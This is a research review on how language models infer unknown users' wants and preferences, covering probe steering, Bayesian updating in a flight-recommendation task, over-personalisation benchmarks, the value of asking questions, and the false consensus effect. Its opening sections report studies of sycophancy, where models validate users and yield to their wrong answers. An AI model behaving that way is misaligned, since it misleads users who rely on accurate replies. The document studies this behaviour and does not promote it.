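Steering towards "this user wants emotional support" made replies more validating with all seven probes for that trait, and steering towards "this user wants information" made them less so. Steering had a small effect on framing and made little difference on trivia or false beliefs about cancer. Reply quality, as scored by a model, fell by about 10 per cent at most, compared with more than 50 per cent with steering that used probes trained directly on sycophancy.

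Llama's activations contain directions that change how much it comforts people, but it is less clear that these directions represent assumptions about the user. A direction could instead represent a warm writing style, which would comfort anyone, whatever the model took them to want. If it did represent the assumption the model states, steering along it should also change that statement. This happened reliably for 17 of 27 probes on the larger Llama and only 15 of 36 on the smaller one. The smaller model's activations also predicted the larger model's scores better than they predicted its own. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the smaller model's scores, but it could also happen if the probes mostly detect distressed or hesitant wording, which any good reader would score in the same way. They concede that the directions may capture features of the language, or that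 something unidentified may drive both the assumption and the reply.

The reported correlations compare the order of the steering strengths with the order of the average ratings, so a correlation of 1 means that the average rating rose at every step, however slightly. Many of the correlations are close to 1, but they don't show how large the effect of steering was.

Cheng and colleagues expected models to be less sycophantic when steered towards assuming that the user wants objectivity. Instead, the replies became more indirect, significantly so with six of the seven probes, and not reliably less validating. The researchers suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and therefore more direct. The rating scale may also contribute, because it counts suggestions such as "you might want to try" as indirect and plain orders as direct, and a balanced answer will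 naturally contain more suggestions. But the scale would not explain why the same steering also made models yield slightly more to users' wrong answers on trivia and correct slightly fewer false beliefs about cancer. Perhaps the probe did not detect the assumption it was meant to detect, or perhaps a model that assumes its user wants objectivity just hedges. The researchers then left objectivity out of their combined result for the traits that should reduce sycophancy, which makes that result look more consistent than it would have under their original prediction.

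### What people expect from a machine

Cheng and colleagues attribute the default to training on text in which people talk to other people. A friend who asks "did I mess up?" often wants comfort, and a model trained on such exchanges may assume that a user does too. They tested one part of this argument, that people expect different things from an AI than from a person.

The researchers used 48 questions worded to invite reassurance, such as "This headache is probably nothing, right?", and 50 Reddit posts. One group of people said what kind of support the asker was mainly seeking. Another group imagined asking an AI the same thing and said what kind of support they would mainly expect. For the 48 questions, 94 per cent of the first group's answers were reassurance or comfort, compared with 58 per cent of the second group's. For the Reddit posts, the figures were 68 and 54 per cent. When the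 researchers rephrased the 48 questions as plain requests for information, the two groups gave almost the same answers.

The comparison is flawed because what an asker seeks differs from what they expect to receive, even from the same listener. A second test mostly avoids this problem. Raters judged what the author of a text wanted, with the text labelled either as a message or as a message to an AI. They again thought that people wanted more information and practical help when writing to an AI.

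The gap is therefore probably real, but it does not make the models' default wrong. Even for an AI, more than half of the answers were reassurance or comfort, so a model that attributes this wish to someone with a fishing question would, by this measure, be right more often than not, though it should be less sure than a friend would be. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, expecting something is also different from wanting it. People may expect information from chatbots because they associate it with computers, and still be glad of some sympathy. The claim that the default comes from human conversation remains untested. Developers also train models on people's ratings of replies, and raters who like being agreed with could produce the same default.

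### People as careful gamblers

A model also has to assume something about how users reason, because this determines what it can conclude from their choices. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied this in models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They defined rational choice as maximising expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. A 50 per cent chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so someone who maximises expected value will always take it over a certain $5, though plenty of people would take the $5.

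The researchers analysed 9,831 such problems from a collection of 13,006, each with the choices of at least 15 people. They asked the models which gamble a person would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option that had the higher expected value. People's choices correlated with that option at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated moderately with people's choices, at 0.61.

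Without step-by-step reasoning, the models treated people as much less rational. GPT-4o's correlation with expected value fell to 0.28, and GPT-4 Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities on some problems. The assumption that people are rational appeared when the models worked through the arithmetic. Many of today's models reason before they answer, which is a reason to expect the same assumption from them.

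As with forced guesses about a user's group, a model asked to name a single choice should name the likelier one, so some excess regularity in its predictions is not a mistake. But Liu and colleagues also asked the models what share of people would choose each gamble, where this effect does not apply, and found much the same pattern. When they had GPT-4o predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational than those it made for humans, and closer to what the humans had actually done.

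When GPT-4o chose for itself, its choices correlated at 0.90 with expected value, so it predicted that people would choose much as it did. It may have been projecting its own way of choosing onto people, but it would have produced the same numbers if it had applied a mistaken theory of human decisions to both itself and others.

### From choices back to preferences

Liu and colleagues then reversed the problem and had the models infer preferences from choices. In an older psychology experiment, people had ranked 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. A standard model of such inferences assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what is worth most to them:

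P(choosing option j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

U_j is the total value of the items in option j, exp is the exponential function, and the denominator sums over all the options. Bayes' rule then turns a choice into evidence about values. Suppose an orange sweet is worth 3 to people who like orange and 1 to everyone else, any other sweet is worth 1, and half of all people like orange. If someone takes an orange sweet when nothing else is on offer, the probability that they like orange stays at 50 per cent. It rises to 64 per cent if they could have had a lemon sweet instead, and to 73 per cent if they could have had both a lemon sweet and a mint instead.

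People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with models of this kind. GPT-4o, with step-by-step reasoning, correlated with people at 0.97 when the items were sweets and 0.87 when they were electric shocks. It therefore interpreted other people's choices much as humans do. This may explain why its picture of human behaviour seems convincing, since people also treat others as more rational than they are.

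An assistant risks reading too much into what a user does. If people chose more erratically than the formula assumes, so that every value counted for half as much, taking the orange sweet over the other two would raise the probability to only 62 per cent. A user who picks the cheapest of three hotels may care a great deal about price, or may have clicked the first one in the list.

### What newer models choose

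Much of the later work measures how models choose for themselves, so it does not directly retest the claim about their predictions. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) come close to the case of an unknown user. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a statement such as "I need a chef's knife" and a choice between a standard and a premium version. In other trials they added a cue suggesting that the purchase was for pleasure (a treat after a small reward) or for use (an ordinary purchase).

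The models were on average more than twice as likely to choose the premium product with a pleasure cue as with a practical one. With no cue, their rate of premium choices was 2.8 times as far from the practical rate as from the pleasure rate, so they chose for someone who had only stated a need almost as if that person were shopping for pleasure. Sun and colleagues mention implicit personalization as one possible explanation for the models' sensitivity to context, but the design can't separate a guess about the user from the model's own preference for premium products. It also doesn't establish that the default is mistaken, since no people answered the same questions, and language models generated the products and scored their quality.

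They mainly asked whether models respond to such cues for the same reasons as people. In the theory they tested, a pleasure cue makes a buyer care more about quality and less about price. Both changes occurred in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue. So the models' choices shifted in the same direction as people's, but usually without the change in priorities that is supposed to explain the shift in people. Step-by-step reasoning did not make the models less sensitive to the cues.

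Models tend to choose more consistently than people do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, found that five models beat human players in a card game with hidden odds. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) compares earlier studies of economic games, most of which found models to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic solution than people. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), each model reasons to a fixed depth that depends on its size, whereas depth varies within a human group. If models expect users to choose as models do, they will overestimate how consistent users are.

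Models may not expect people to reason perfectly, however. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) uses a game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who thinks the others guess at random, and so average 50, should say 33. One who expects the others to say 33 should say 22, and among perfectly rational players everyone says 0. People mostly say 33 or 22, so the best number depends on who else is playing. The paper concludes that models rate people as less rational than themselves, which means they are not simply treating people as perfect reasoners. Sun and colleagues also note that models have become better at predicting human behaviour in some settings, so the 2024 result is best read as describing the models of that year.

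### Choices that reveal very little

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) described choices that they believed revealed no preference, and tested what models concluded from them. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 to 26, 111 to 109 and 413 to 407. Anyone who wanted more money would choose the same way. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 of one currency or the other and a guaranteed amount of one of them.

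Both models took the certain amount more often when it was in Tenits. The researchers swapped the currency names in half of the sessions, and the effect reversed. The effect was about as large as in a companion experiment in which people gave up money to get their favourite currency. GPT-4o also attributed a preference for Tenits to people in every written answer.

This inference is more reasonable than Yechiam and Tarabeih allow. They began the prompt by stating that people tend to treat the two currencies differently, which rules out indifference. If v is what one Tana is worth to people, measured in Tenits, then preferring 413 Tenits to 407 Tanas means that

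407 × v < 413, so v < 1.015

People could therefore favour Tanas by at most 1.5 per cent, but Tenits by any amount. A careful reader who believed the opening statement would also conclude that Tenits were probably the favourite. The experiment would be a better test of faulty inference without that statement.

In experiments by Yechiam and Tarabeih, models choosing for themselves moved towards what the researchers had told them about people. In a further test, the models read about an experiment in which most people turned down a coin toss that would win them $6 or lose them $5. The models then accepted fewer such bets than they did after reading that most people took them, and it made no difference whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583. So when a model's own choice matches the one it attributes to a user, its picture of people may have shaped its own choice, which is the reverse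 of projection.

### Defaults that developers write down

Developers also tell their models what to assume about unknown users. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi lists the defaults in the first version of the Model Spec, from 2024. One is to "assume best intentions from the user or developer", which attributes an aim to everyone. Another is not to try to change anyone's mind. A model that followed the second default closely would not challenge a user's mistaken framing, and Cheng and colleagues would count that as sycophancy even if the model had made no assumption about whether the user wanted validation.

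In a version from April of the following year, OpenAI (2025) explains why it writes such defaults, using the example of a request for code with no context or guidance on style. The model has to choose some style, and OpenAI would like to influence that choice. Users must override some defaults explicitly, but context, background knowledge or the user's history can also implicitly override a "guideline". For instance, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI prefers to make as many instructions as possible guidelines, to avoid being paternalistic. In Bayesian terms, a guideline is a prior that OpenAI writes and the model can revise based on the conversation. It also lets the model act on inferred preferences, even though those inferences are uncertain.

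Anthropic's instruction to treat an unknown user as a relatively trusted adult covers intentions and age, but not whether that adult wants comfort or a verdict. OpenAI's later wording, "an average, reasonable human being", covers more but can support conflicting assumptions, because the average person is not always reasonable. In Liu and colleagues' gambling data, people often passed up the option with the higher expected value. Suppose most people who buy a television also pay for a warranty that costs more than it is likely to return. A model ordering a television for a new customer would add the warranty if it attributed average preferences to them, but not if it attributed reasonable ones.

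## How do models revise their guess when the user reveals more?

When a user turns down the cheapest flight, a good assistant should revise its guess about their priorities before making its next recommendation. The right amount of revision depends on how sure the assistant was beforehand and on how reliably people choose what they prefer. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) designed a task simple enough that this amount can be calculated exactly.

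### One update by hand

In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, and a simulated user then reveals which one they wanted. The users never state their preferences. Each user has a hidden weight for every feature (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), and a negative weight means that they want less of it. With each feature on a scale from 0 to 1, the user picks the flight with the highest value:

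value = Σ (weight × feature)

Four features, each with five possible weights, give 625 combinations, or 624 without the one where the user is indifferent to everything. Qiu and colleagues compared the models with a "Bayesian assistant", a program that starts by treating all 624 as equally likely. After each of the user's choices, it rules out every combination that would have led to a different choice. It then averages the remaining weights and recommends the best flight by that average.

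In a hypothetical example with only two candidates, a thrifty user has a weight of −1 for price and −0.5 for duration, while a hurried user has −0.5 for price and −1 for duration. Neither cares about stops or departure time.

| Flight | Price | Duration | Value to thrifty user | Value to hurried user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.50 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.75 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

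Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent sure that the user is thrifty. Its average weights are −0.95 for price and −0.55 for duration, so it recommends Flight 1, but the user picks Flight 2. A thrifty user would never do that under the rules of the task, so this one choice reduces the probability that the user is thrifty from 90 per cent to zero.

Real people are less consistent. If users pick their best flight 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time, the same choice gives

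P(hurried | Flight 2) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47

A second choice of the same kind would raise this to 88 per cent. After the first choice, the assistant still rates "thrifty" as slightly more likely, but its average weights (about −0.76 and −0.74) already favour Flight 2. The assistant can therefore change its recommendation before it changes its guess about the kind of user.

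### Models that barely revise

After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistants on 100 new sets of flights. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

| Assistant | Correct after round 1 (%) | Correct after round 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
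| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian assistant | 58 | 81 |

Most of the models improved little after the first round, though Llama 3 70B gained 13 points. Neither running 30 rounds instead of five nor prompting the model to think step by step made much difference for Gemma 2 9B. All the models tested are now at least a generation old, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how models trained to reason at length would do.

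Gemma had difficulty using preferences as well as inferring them. When the researchers gave it the Bayesian assistant's conclusions about the user, it still recommended the right flight only 38 per cent of the time. They also asked Gemma to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, and calculated the best flight from those ratings. The calculated flight was right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for Gemma's own recommendations, so the ratings evidently contained more information about the user than the recommendations reflected.

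Gemma's starting assumptions also persisted. After five rounds, its accuracy was significantly lower for users whose weights were further from those assumptions. In one example, it kept assigning high probability to weights that the user's choices had already ruled out.

With real people, the untrained models did well from the start but still did not improve over the rounds. Qiu and colleagues had 500 people rate their own preferences and then choose flights, and most preferred cheaper flights. Gemma's accuracy with simulated users rose from 37 to about 60 per cent when the researchers limited those users to preference weights that real people had reported. A default that suits most people can therefore hide a failure to learn about any particular person. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes untrained models as often relying on simple heuristics, such as assuming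 that everyone wants the cheapest option. This description fits Gemini 1.5 Pro, which predicted that users would prefer cheap, short and early flights. It fits Gemma less well, because Gemma mostly answered "no preference" when asked about a user it had no information on, except that it predicted a preference for fewer stops.

### Learning from educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of each of the three smallest models. One version learned to imitate an oracle that always recommends the flight the user wants, and the other learned to imitate the Bayesian assistant, which is often wrong in the early rounds. Imitating the assistant worked better. After five rounds, Gemma was right 76 per cent of the time when trained on the assistant's answers and 61 per cent when trained on the oracle's. The figures were 75 and 62 per cent for Llama, and 68 and 53 per cent for Qwen.

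The Bayesian assistant's recommendations make better training data than the oracle's, even though some are wrong, because they depend only on what the user has done so far. The oracle's first recommendation relies on information that the conversation doesn't contain, so a model can't learn from it how to make a guess from the evidence. The errors alone do not explain the benefit, because Gemma reached only 45 per cent when the researchers replaced 40 per cent of the oracle's answers with random mistakes.

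The Bayesian assistant's starting assumptions mattered less than how it revised them. Gemma reached 71 per cent accuracy when the assistant it imitated started from Gemma's own assumptions, and 66 per cent when the assistant started from the opposite ones. The training also raised Gemma's final accuracy on tasks it wasn't trained on, from 37 to 66 per cent on hotels and from 54 to 73 per cent on a shopping task with real products.

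The Bayesian assistant is an ideal only for users whose choices never contradict their weights. People's choices matched their stated preferences 60 per cent of the time, and with these users the models trained on the assistant's guesses did better than the assistant. This is probably because, under the all-or-nothing rule, one careless choice can permanently rule out a user's true weights.

### Actions, policies and beliefs

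A model could recommend the same flights as the Bayesian assistant without having similar beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, therefore examined the fine-tuned models at three levels: the flight a model recommends (the best action), the probability it gives to each of the three flights (the choice policy), and the probabilities of the possible preferences behind that policy (the beliefs). Different beliefs can lead to the same policy, and different policies to the same action, so agreement on the action proves little about agreement on policy or beliefs.

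For the action, the guesses of the version of Gemma trained on the assistant's guesses matched the assistant's 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the version trained on the oracle's answers. The untrained model was near chance.

The two trained versions also differed in how they went wrong. When the first version disagreed with the assistant, it put 52 per cent of its probability on the assistant's second choice and 17 per cent on the assistant's last. The oracle-trained version put 48 per cent on the second choice and 26 per cent on the last. The first version's uncertainty was also more closely correlated with the assistant's, at 0.61 against 0.30 for the oracle-trained version.

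Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the assistant's beliefs from Gemma's activations. They measured the divergence between the predictions and those beliefs, with zero meaning a perfect match. For beliefs after the fifth choice, the best probes scored 0.35 on the version of Gemma trained on the assistant's guesses and 0.45 on the oracle-trained version. The same method found almost nothing in the untrained model, which makes it unlikely that the probes merely picked up the user's choices from the text, as earlier probes for age and gender might have done.

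A model can contain such information without using it, so the researchers also edited that information. They averaged the activations from conversations with, for example, a user who strongly prefers cheap flights, and blended this average into another conversation. They checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The version trained on the assistant's guesses passed 77 per cent of the time, while the oracle-trained version passed 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Edits to a single layer and token had no effect, so the information seems to be spread across the network.

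In a final test, Tsvilodub and colleagues fed the decoded beliefs into the Bayesian assistant's own formula for choosing a flight. For the version trained on the assistant's guesses, this raised agreement with the assistant only from 84 to 86 per cent, so the model was already acting on its beliefs about as well as they allowed. For the oracle-trained version, agreement rose by nine points, which suggests that its activations contained information it was not using. But the probes had been trained to match the assistant's beliefs, so part of that improvement may have come from them. They also found that the model's policy was not reliably better in conversations where its beliefs were decoded better. The evidence that Gemma acts on these beliefs therefore comes mainly from the edits.

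### Preferences in the wrong place

With stored preferences, models often make the opposite mistake and apply what they have learned about a user where it is irrelevant. Feng, Gan and colleagues give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to fall asleep to. The user's taste in music is almost no evidence of what they want to hear at bedtime.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a benchmark that pairs such preferences with requests. The model has to decide whether to ignore the preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate. People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, 28 per cent for GPT-4.1, 12 per cent for GPT-5 and 6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, even though the models were prompted to judge whether each preference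 applied. With several preferences at once, people judged every preference correctly in 73 per cent of cases and the models in 2 to 6 per cent. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models do worse at ignoring preferences, but Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the four, had the lowest score.

Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, makes use of what the user left out. It considers several possible intentions, i, and compares them using the request, q, and the stored preferences, m:

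P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

The middle term is the probability that someone with this intention would have phrased the request this way. A user who wanted drumming at bedtime would probably have mentioned it. RP-Reasoner can't calculate these probabilities, so it has a language model rank the intentions on each of the two terms and adds up the ranks. On requests with several preferences, 24 per cent of its answers were fully correct, compared with 7 per cent for step-by-step prompting. Feng and colleagues also report that it resolved about 80 per cent of the failures they had collected from a commercial assistant. But an ordinary prompt already got 48 per cent of those cases fully right, while RP-Reasoner got 73 per cent.

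Models may recognise that a preference is irrelevant and apply it anyway. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) asked newer models either to label each stored preference "apply" or "suppress", or to write a reply. On the BenchPreS benchmark, Gemma 4 31B labelled 99 per cent of the unsuitable preferences correctly, but a judge model gave its replies 9.4 out of 10 for how far they reflected those same preferences. Linear probes could still identify from the activations which preferences applied, so the information was still present.

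Jang and colleagues then had the models label the preferences first and reply afterwards, in a single response. Ministral 3 8B had correctly suppressed 84 per cent of the unsuitable BenchPreS preferences when labelling was its only task. With a reply to write as well, it suppressed 19 per cent. To find out why, the researchers measured how strongly the model leaned towards "apply":

s = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

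The scores for both kinds of preference rose in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and in nearly every test the models separated the two kinds about as well as before. If the models had become worse at telling them apart, the scores for the two kinds would have become more similar. Mentioning in the prompt that a reply would follow was enough to raise the scores, and replacing the reply with the fixed sentence "Task completed." mostly removed the effect.

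In Bayesian terms, adding a constant to the log-odds has the same effect as changing the prior. For Ministral 3 8B on BenchPreS, the log-odds of "apply" rose by about 3 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 20. Odds of ten to one against applying a preference would become two to one in favour. The default therefore depends on the task as well as on the user. A researcher who only asks a model for its judgement may measure a different default from the one behind its replies.

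With the average rise subtracted from the score, Ministral suppressed 71 per cent of unsuitable preferences on BenchPreS, up from 15 per cent. The replies improved less on RPEval's explicitly stated preferences, where the judge's score for unwanted content fell from 5.4 to 4.9 for Ministral and stayed the same for Gemma. Deciding in a separate call and then passing on the labels worked much better on BenchPreS, where it lowered Gemma's score to 1.1.

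The models Jang and colleagues tested also judged RPEval's explicit preferences far better than the models in the original study did. When they only had to label the preferences, they correctly suppressed 72 to 81 per cent of the irrelevant ones. The models were newer, the prompts were different, and the researchers had translated the dataset from Chinese, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

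### Guessing instead of asking

An assistant can also settle on a guess when it could ask. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a user who tells a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the user's current account and triggers overdraft fees.

Researchers tested for this kind of failure with planning problems, such as stacking blocks or directing planetary rovers. Each of four models received some of a person's goals and the person's intended plan, which contained hints about the other goals, and had to name all of them. None of the models asked a question first. However, the prompts told them to identify the goals, so stopping to ask would have gone against their instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often models would ask in an open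 conversation.

In a second experiment, three of the models had to write questions, and another language model, which knew the goals, answered in the person's place. Gemma 4 26B named exactly the right goals in 42 per cent of the block-stacking problems, up from 13 per cent, but Qwen3.5 27B fell from 52 to 37 per cent on the rover problems. Across all five kinds of problem, the share of Qwen's answers that included goals the person did not have rose from 11 to 36 per cent. The model answering the questions sometimes listed the goals outright and sometimes gave false information, so the experiment can't separate the value of asking from the quality of the answers.

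### When is a question worth its cost?

Decision theory has a standard measure for this, the value of information. It is the expected result of acting after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of acting now:

VOI = Σ_x P(x) × max_a E[U(a) | x] − max_a E[U(a)]

Here x is a possible answer, a is an action, and U is how good the outcome is for the user. The assistant should ask a question when the value of information exceeds the burden of asking, which includes the demand on the user's time and patience.

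Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the user wants the rent paid now and a 10 per cent chance that they want to wait. Paying now costs a user who wanted to wait $40 in overdraft fees, and waiting costs a user who wanted to pay now a $50 late fee. If the chatbot doesn't ask, its best choice is to pay now, with an expected loss of 0.1 × $40 = $4. A truthful answer would reduce the loss to zero, so the question is worth $4. If the user would pay only $1 to avoid answering, the chatbot should ask.

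A safe option makes the question less valuable. If the chatbot could pay today by card for a fee of 50 cents, with no risk of an overdraft, that option would suit either kind of user almost perfectly, and the question would be worth only 50 cents. The same reasoning explains why an assistant might suggest a lentil curry to everyone without asking about their diet.

The calculation also depends on the default, so a mistaken default can keep a chatbot from asking the question that would correct it. For example, a chatbot that put the chance of a user wanting to wait at 1 per cent would value the question at 40 cents and would not ask, even though the question is really worth $4.

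A related approach is to choose questions by information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. Sikes and Sreedharan cite earlier work that uses language models to find such questions. Information gain is easier to calculate because it does not require a value for every outcome, but it can lead the assistant to ask questions whose answers would not change what it does.

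Qiu and colleagues tested how much informative evidence could help in the flight task, although their assistants did not ask questions. They selected sets of flights for which the user's choice would raise the probability of the user's true weights the most:

gain = log P(true weights | choice) − log P(true weights)

With the most informative sets, the Bayesian assistant became almost perfect. Both fine-tuned versions of Gemma also improved, especially the one trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses. The original Gemma could not use the extra information and did no better than with uninformative sets. These results are close to a best case, because selecting the sets required the user's true weights, which a real assistant would not know.

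### What the speed of revision measures

If we know how strong the contrary evidence is, we can judge how strong a model's default guess was by how quickly the model abandons it. In the hypothetical case, a hurried user was eight times as likely as a thrifty one to choose Flight 2, so each such choice multiplies the odds of "hurried" by eight. An assistant that starts out 90 per cent sure of "thrifty" needs two of these choices to change its mind, while one that starts out 99 per cent sure needs three.

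But slow revision can also come from giving evidence too little weight. Suppose an assistant treated each choice as only twice as likely from a hurried user as from one who isn't hurried. A 90 per cent default would then take four choices to overturn, more than a 99 per cent default would take if the assistant weighed the evidence correctly. Gemma's flat results over 30 rounds are therefore poor evidence of a strong default, especially as its answers contained almost no explicit assumptions about price or duration. Revealing facts one at a time and asking for a probability after each would help separate the two explanations, because the first answer would show how strong the default is and the later changes would show how much weight the evidence gets.

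We can't tell from either number where the default came from. A model that is 90 per cent sure that a stranger wants the cheapest flight will revise that guess in the same way whether it would choose that flight itself, has learned that most passengers choose it, or assumes that everyone likes to save money. Qiu and colleagues measured what the models expected users to prefer but did not ask the models to choose flights for themselves, so the models' early success with real people is consistent with all three explanations.

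## How much do people project their own preferences onto strangers, and is it a mistake?

When researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing an embarrassing sign, those who agreed thought most others would agree too, and those who refused thought most would refuse. The two groups' estimates differed by about 30 percentage points, a gap known as the false consensus effect. Some of this gap is justified, because a person's own choice is evidence about what other people would choose. A short calculation gives the size of the justified part and helps show whether the same reasoning could justify a language model's projections.

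### The original studies

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a shopper praises a supermarket to a stranger, who then reveals a film crew and asks to use the remarks in a commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option before saying what they would do themselves.

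| Choice | Students who made it (%) | Their average estimate (%) | Other students' estimate (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the release for the commercial | 66 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 18.3 |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80 | 67.4 | 45.9 | 21.5 |
| Pay a speeding fine without contesting it | 46 | 71.8 | 51.7 | 20.1 |
| Vote to cut back the space programme | 40 | 47.9 | 39.0 | 8.9 |

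The average gap of 17 points is the difference between the two groups of students' estimates, not between their estimates and the actual figures. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, define the effect as overestimating how many people share one's views, but the students who would write alone underestimated, guessing that 67 per cent would do the same when 80 per cent did. They still count as showing the effect because the students who preferred group papers guessed that only 46 per cent would write alone.

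Tastes produced a weaker effect than opinions. In a second study, 80 students placed themselves in one of two categories on each of 34 usable questions and estimated what percentage of college students belonged in each. On 32 of the questions, students who placed themselves in a category gave it a higher average estimate than the other students did. The gap averaged only 6 points on the five questions about personal preferences, ranging from 15 for brown or white bread to slightly below zero for basketball or football. Supporters and non-supporters of the women's liberation movement were 24 points apart. An assistant that suggests dinners is mostly guessing about personal preferences, such as which bread someone likes.

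In one of the last two studies, the researchers asked 80 students to spend half an hour on campus wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and 60 per cent agreed. Those who agreed estimated that 62 per cent of students would do the same, while those who refused estimated 33 per cent. That gap of 29 points rose to 40 for "Repent" alone. In the other study, 104 students only imagined the request, and their gap was 31 points, close to the overall gap among those who were actually asked.

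The students also drew stronger conclusions about personality from choices they would not have made. Those who refused to wear the sign inferred more about someone who wore it than about someone who refused. Those who agreed to wear it found the two choices about equally revealing.

Later work has confirmed the effect many times. Zubrod and colleagues describe a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests, which found a moderate effect. It tended to be larger when people answered few questions and gave their estimates before making their own choice. The four-story study had both features, so its gaps may be larger than in a typical study.

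### One choice as one observation

In 1989, the psychologist Robyn Dawes re-examined these data and argued that the students had been right to treat their own choices as common. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) explains his argument before criticising it. The argument assumes that a person is a random member of the population they are estimating, so their own choice is a sample of one.

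Let p be the share of people who choose option A over option B. Suppose that someone knows nothing about p, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This is a uniform prior. If the person then finds that they would choose A themselves, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of that observation, which is p. The result is a density of 2p, where the 2 makes the total probability one. The best estimate of the share is the average of p under this density:

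∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

Someone who would choose B multiplies by 1 − p instead and gets 1/3. Neither person has made an error in reasoning. Their estimates differ by 33 percentage points because they have different evidence and neither knows what the other chose.

Large misjudgements can be reasonable on this account. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) gives the example of a group of students, 30 per cent of whom believed that aliens with technology exist. The believers thought that about 60 per cent of their peers agreed, which was twice the true figure, but a believer with no other information should have guessed 67 per cent.

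By this standard, the original studies contain little evidence of a mistake. The average gaps, 17 points for the stories and 29 for the sign, are both below 33, and only the "Repent" group had a larger gap than that. The standard is generous, though, because Stanford students presumably already knew something about other Stanford students.

More knowledge shrinks the gap that a person can justify. With a uniform prior, someone who has seen k people out of n choose A should estimate the share at (k + 1)/(n + 2). Adding one's own choice to the n others gives

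A-chooser: (k + 2)/(n + 3)

B-chooser: (k + 1)/(n + 3)

Justified gap: 1/(n + 3)

The gap shrinks as they see more people, regardless of what those people chose. It is 33 points when they have seen no one else, 25 after one other person, 17 after three and 4.3 (1/23) after 20.

Projection can also make people more accurate, an argument that Krueger and Clement trace to Hoch in 1987. If 70 per cent of people prefer A to B, and each person knows only their own preference and assumes that most people share it, 70 per cent of them will be right.

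Krueger and Clement found support for this when they had 122 students agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry", and then estimate how many adults would agree with each. The estimates correlated with the true percentages at only 0.07. The students' slight accuracy came from projecting, since the correlation fell to 0.01 once the researchers statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers.

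### What people do with more evidence

Krueger and Clement replied that people who reason like statisticians should project less as they learn more. To test this, they described the sign study to 222 students and asked them to estimate how many of its participants had agreed to wear the board. The students then imagined meeting one participant at random who had agreed, then three, then 20, and gave a new estimate each time.

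Before meeting anyone, students who would have worn the sign gave estimates 19.8 points higher than those who would have refused. After 20 people had all agreed to wear it, the gap was still 14.9 points, when a gap of 4.3 was justified. (Krueger and Clement give 4.5, because they count a student's own choice as one of the 20.) Both groups' estimates were also much too low. The willing students estimated 67 per cent and the unwilling ones 52, but even an unwilling student should have estimated 21/23, or 91 per cent.

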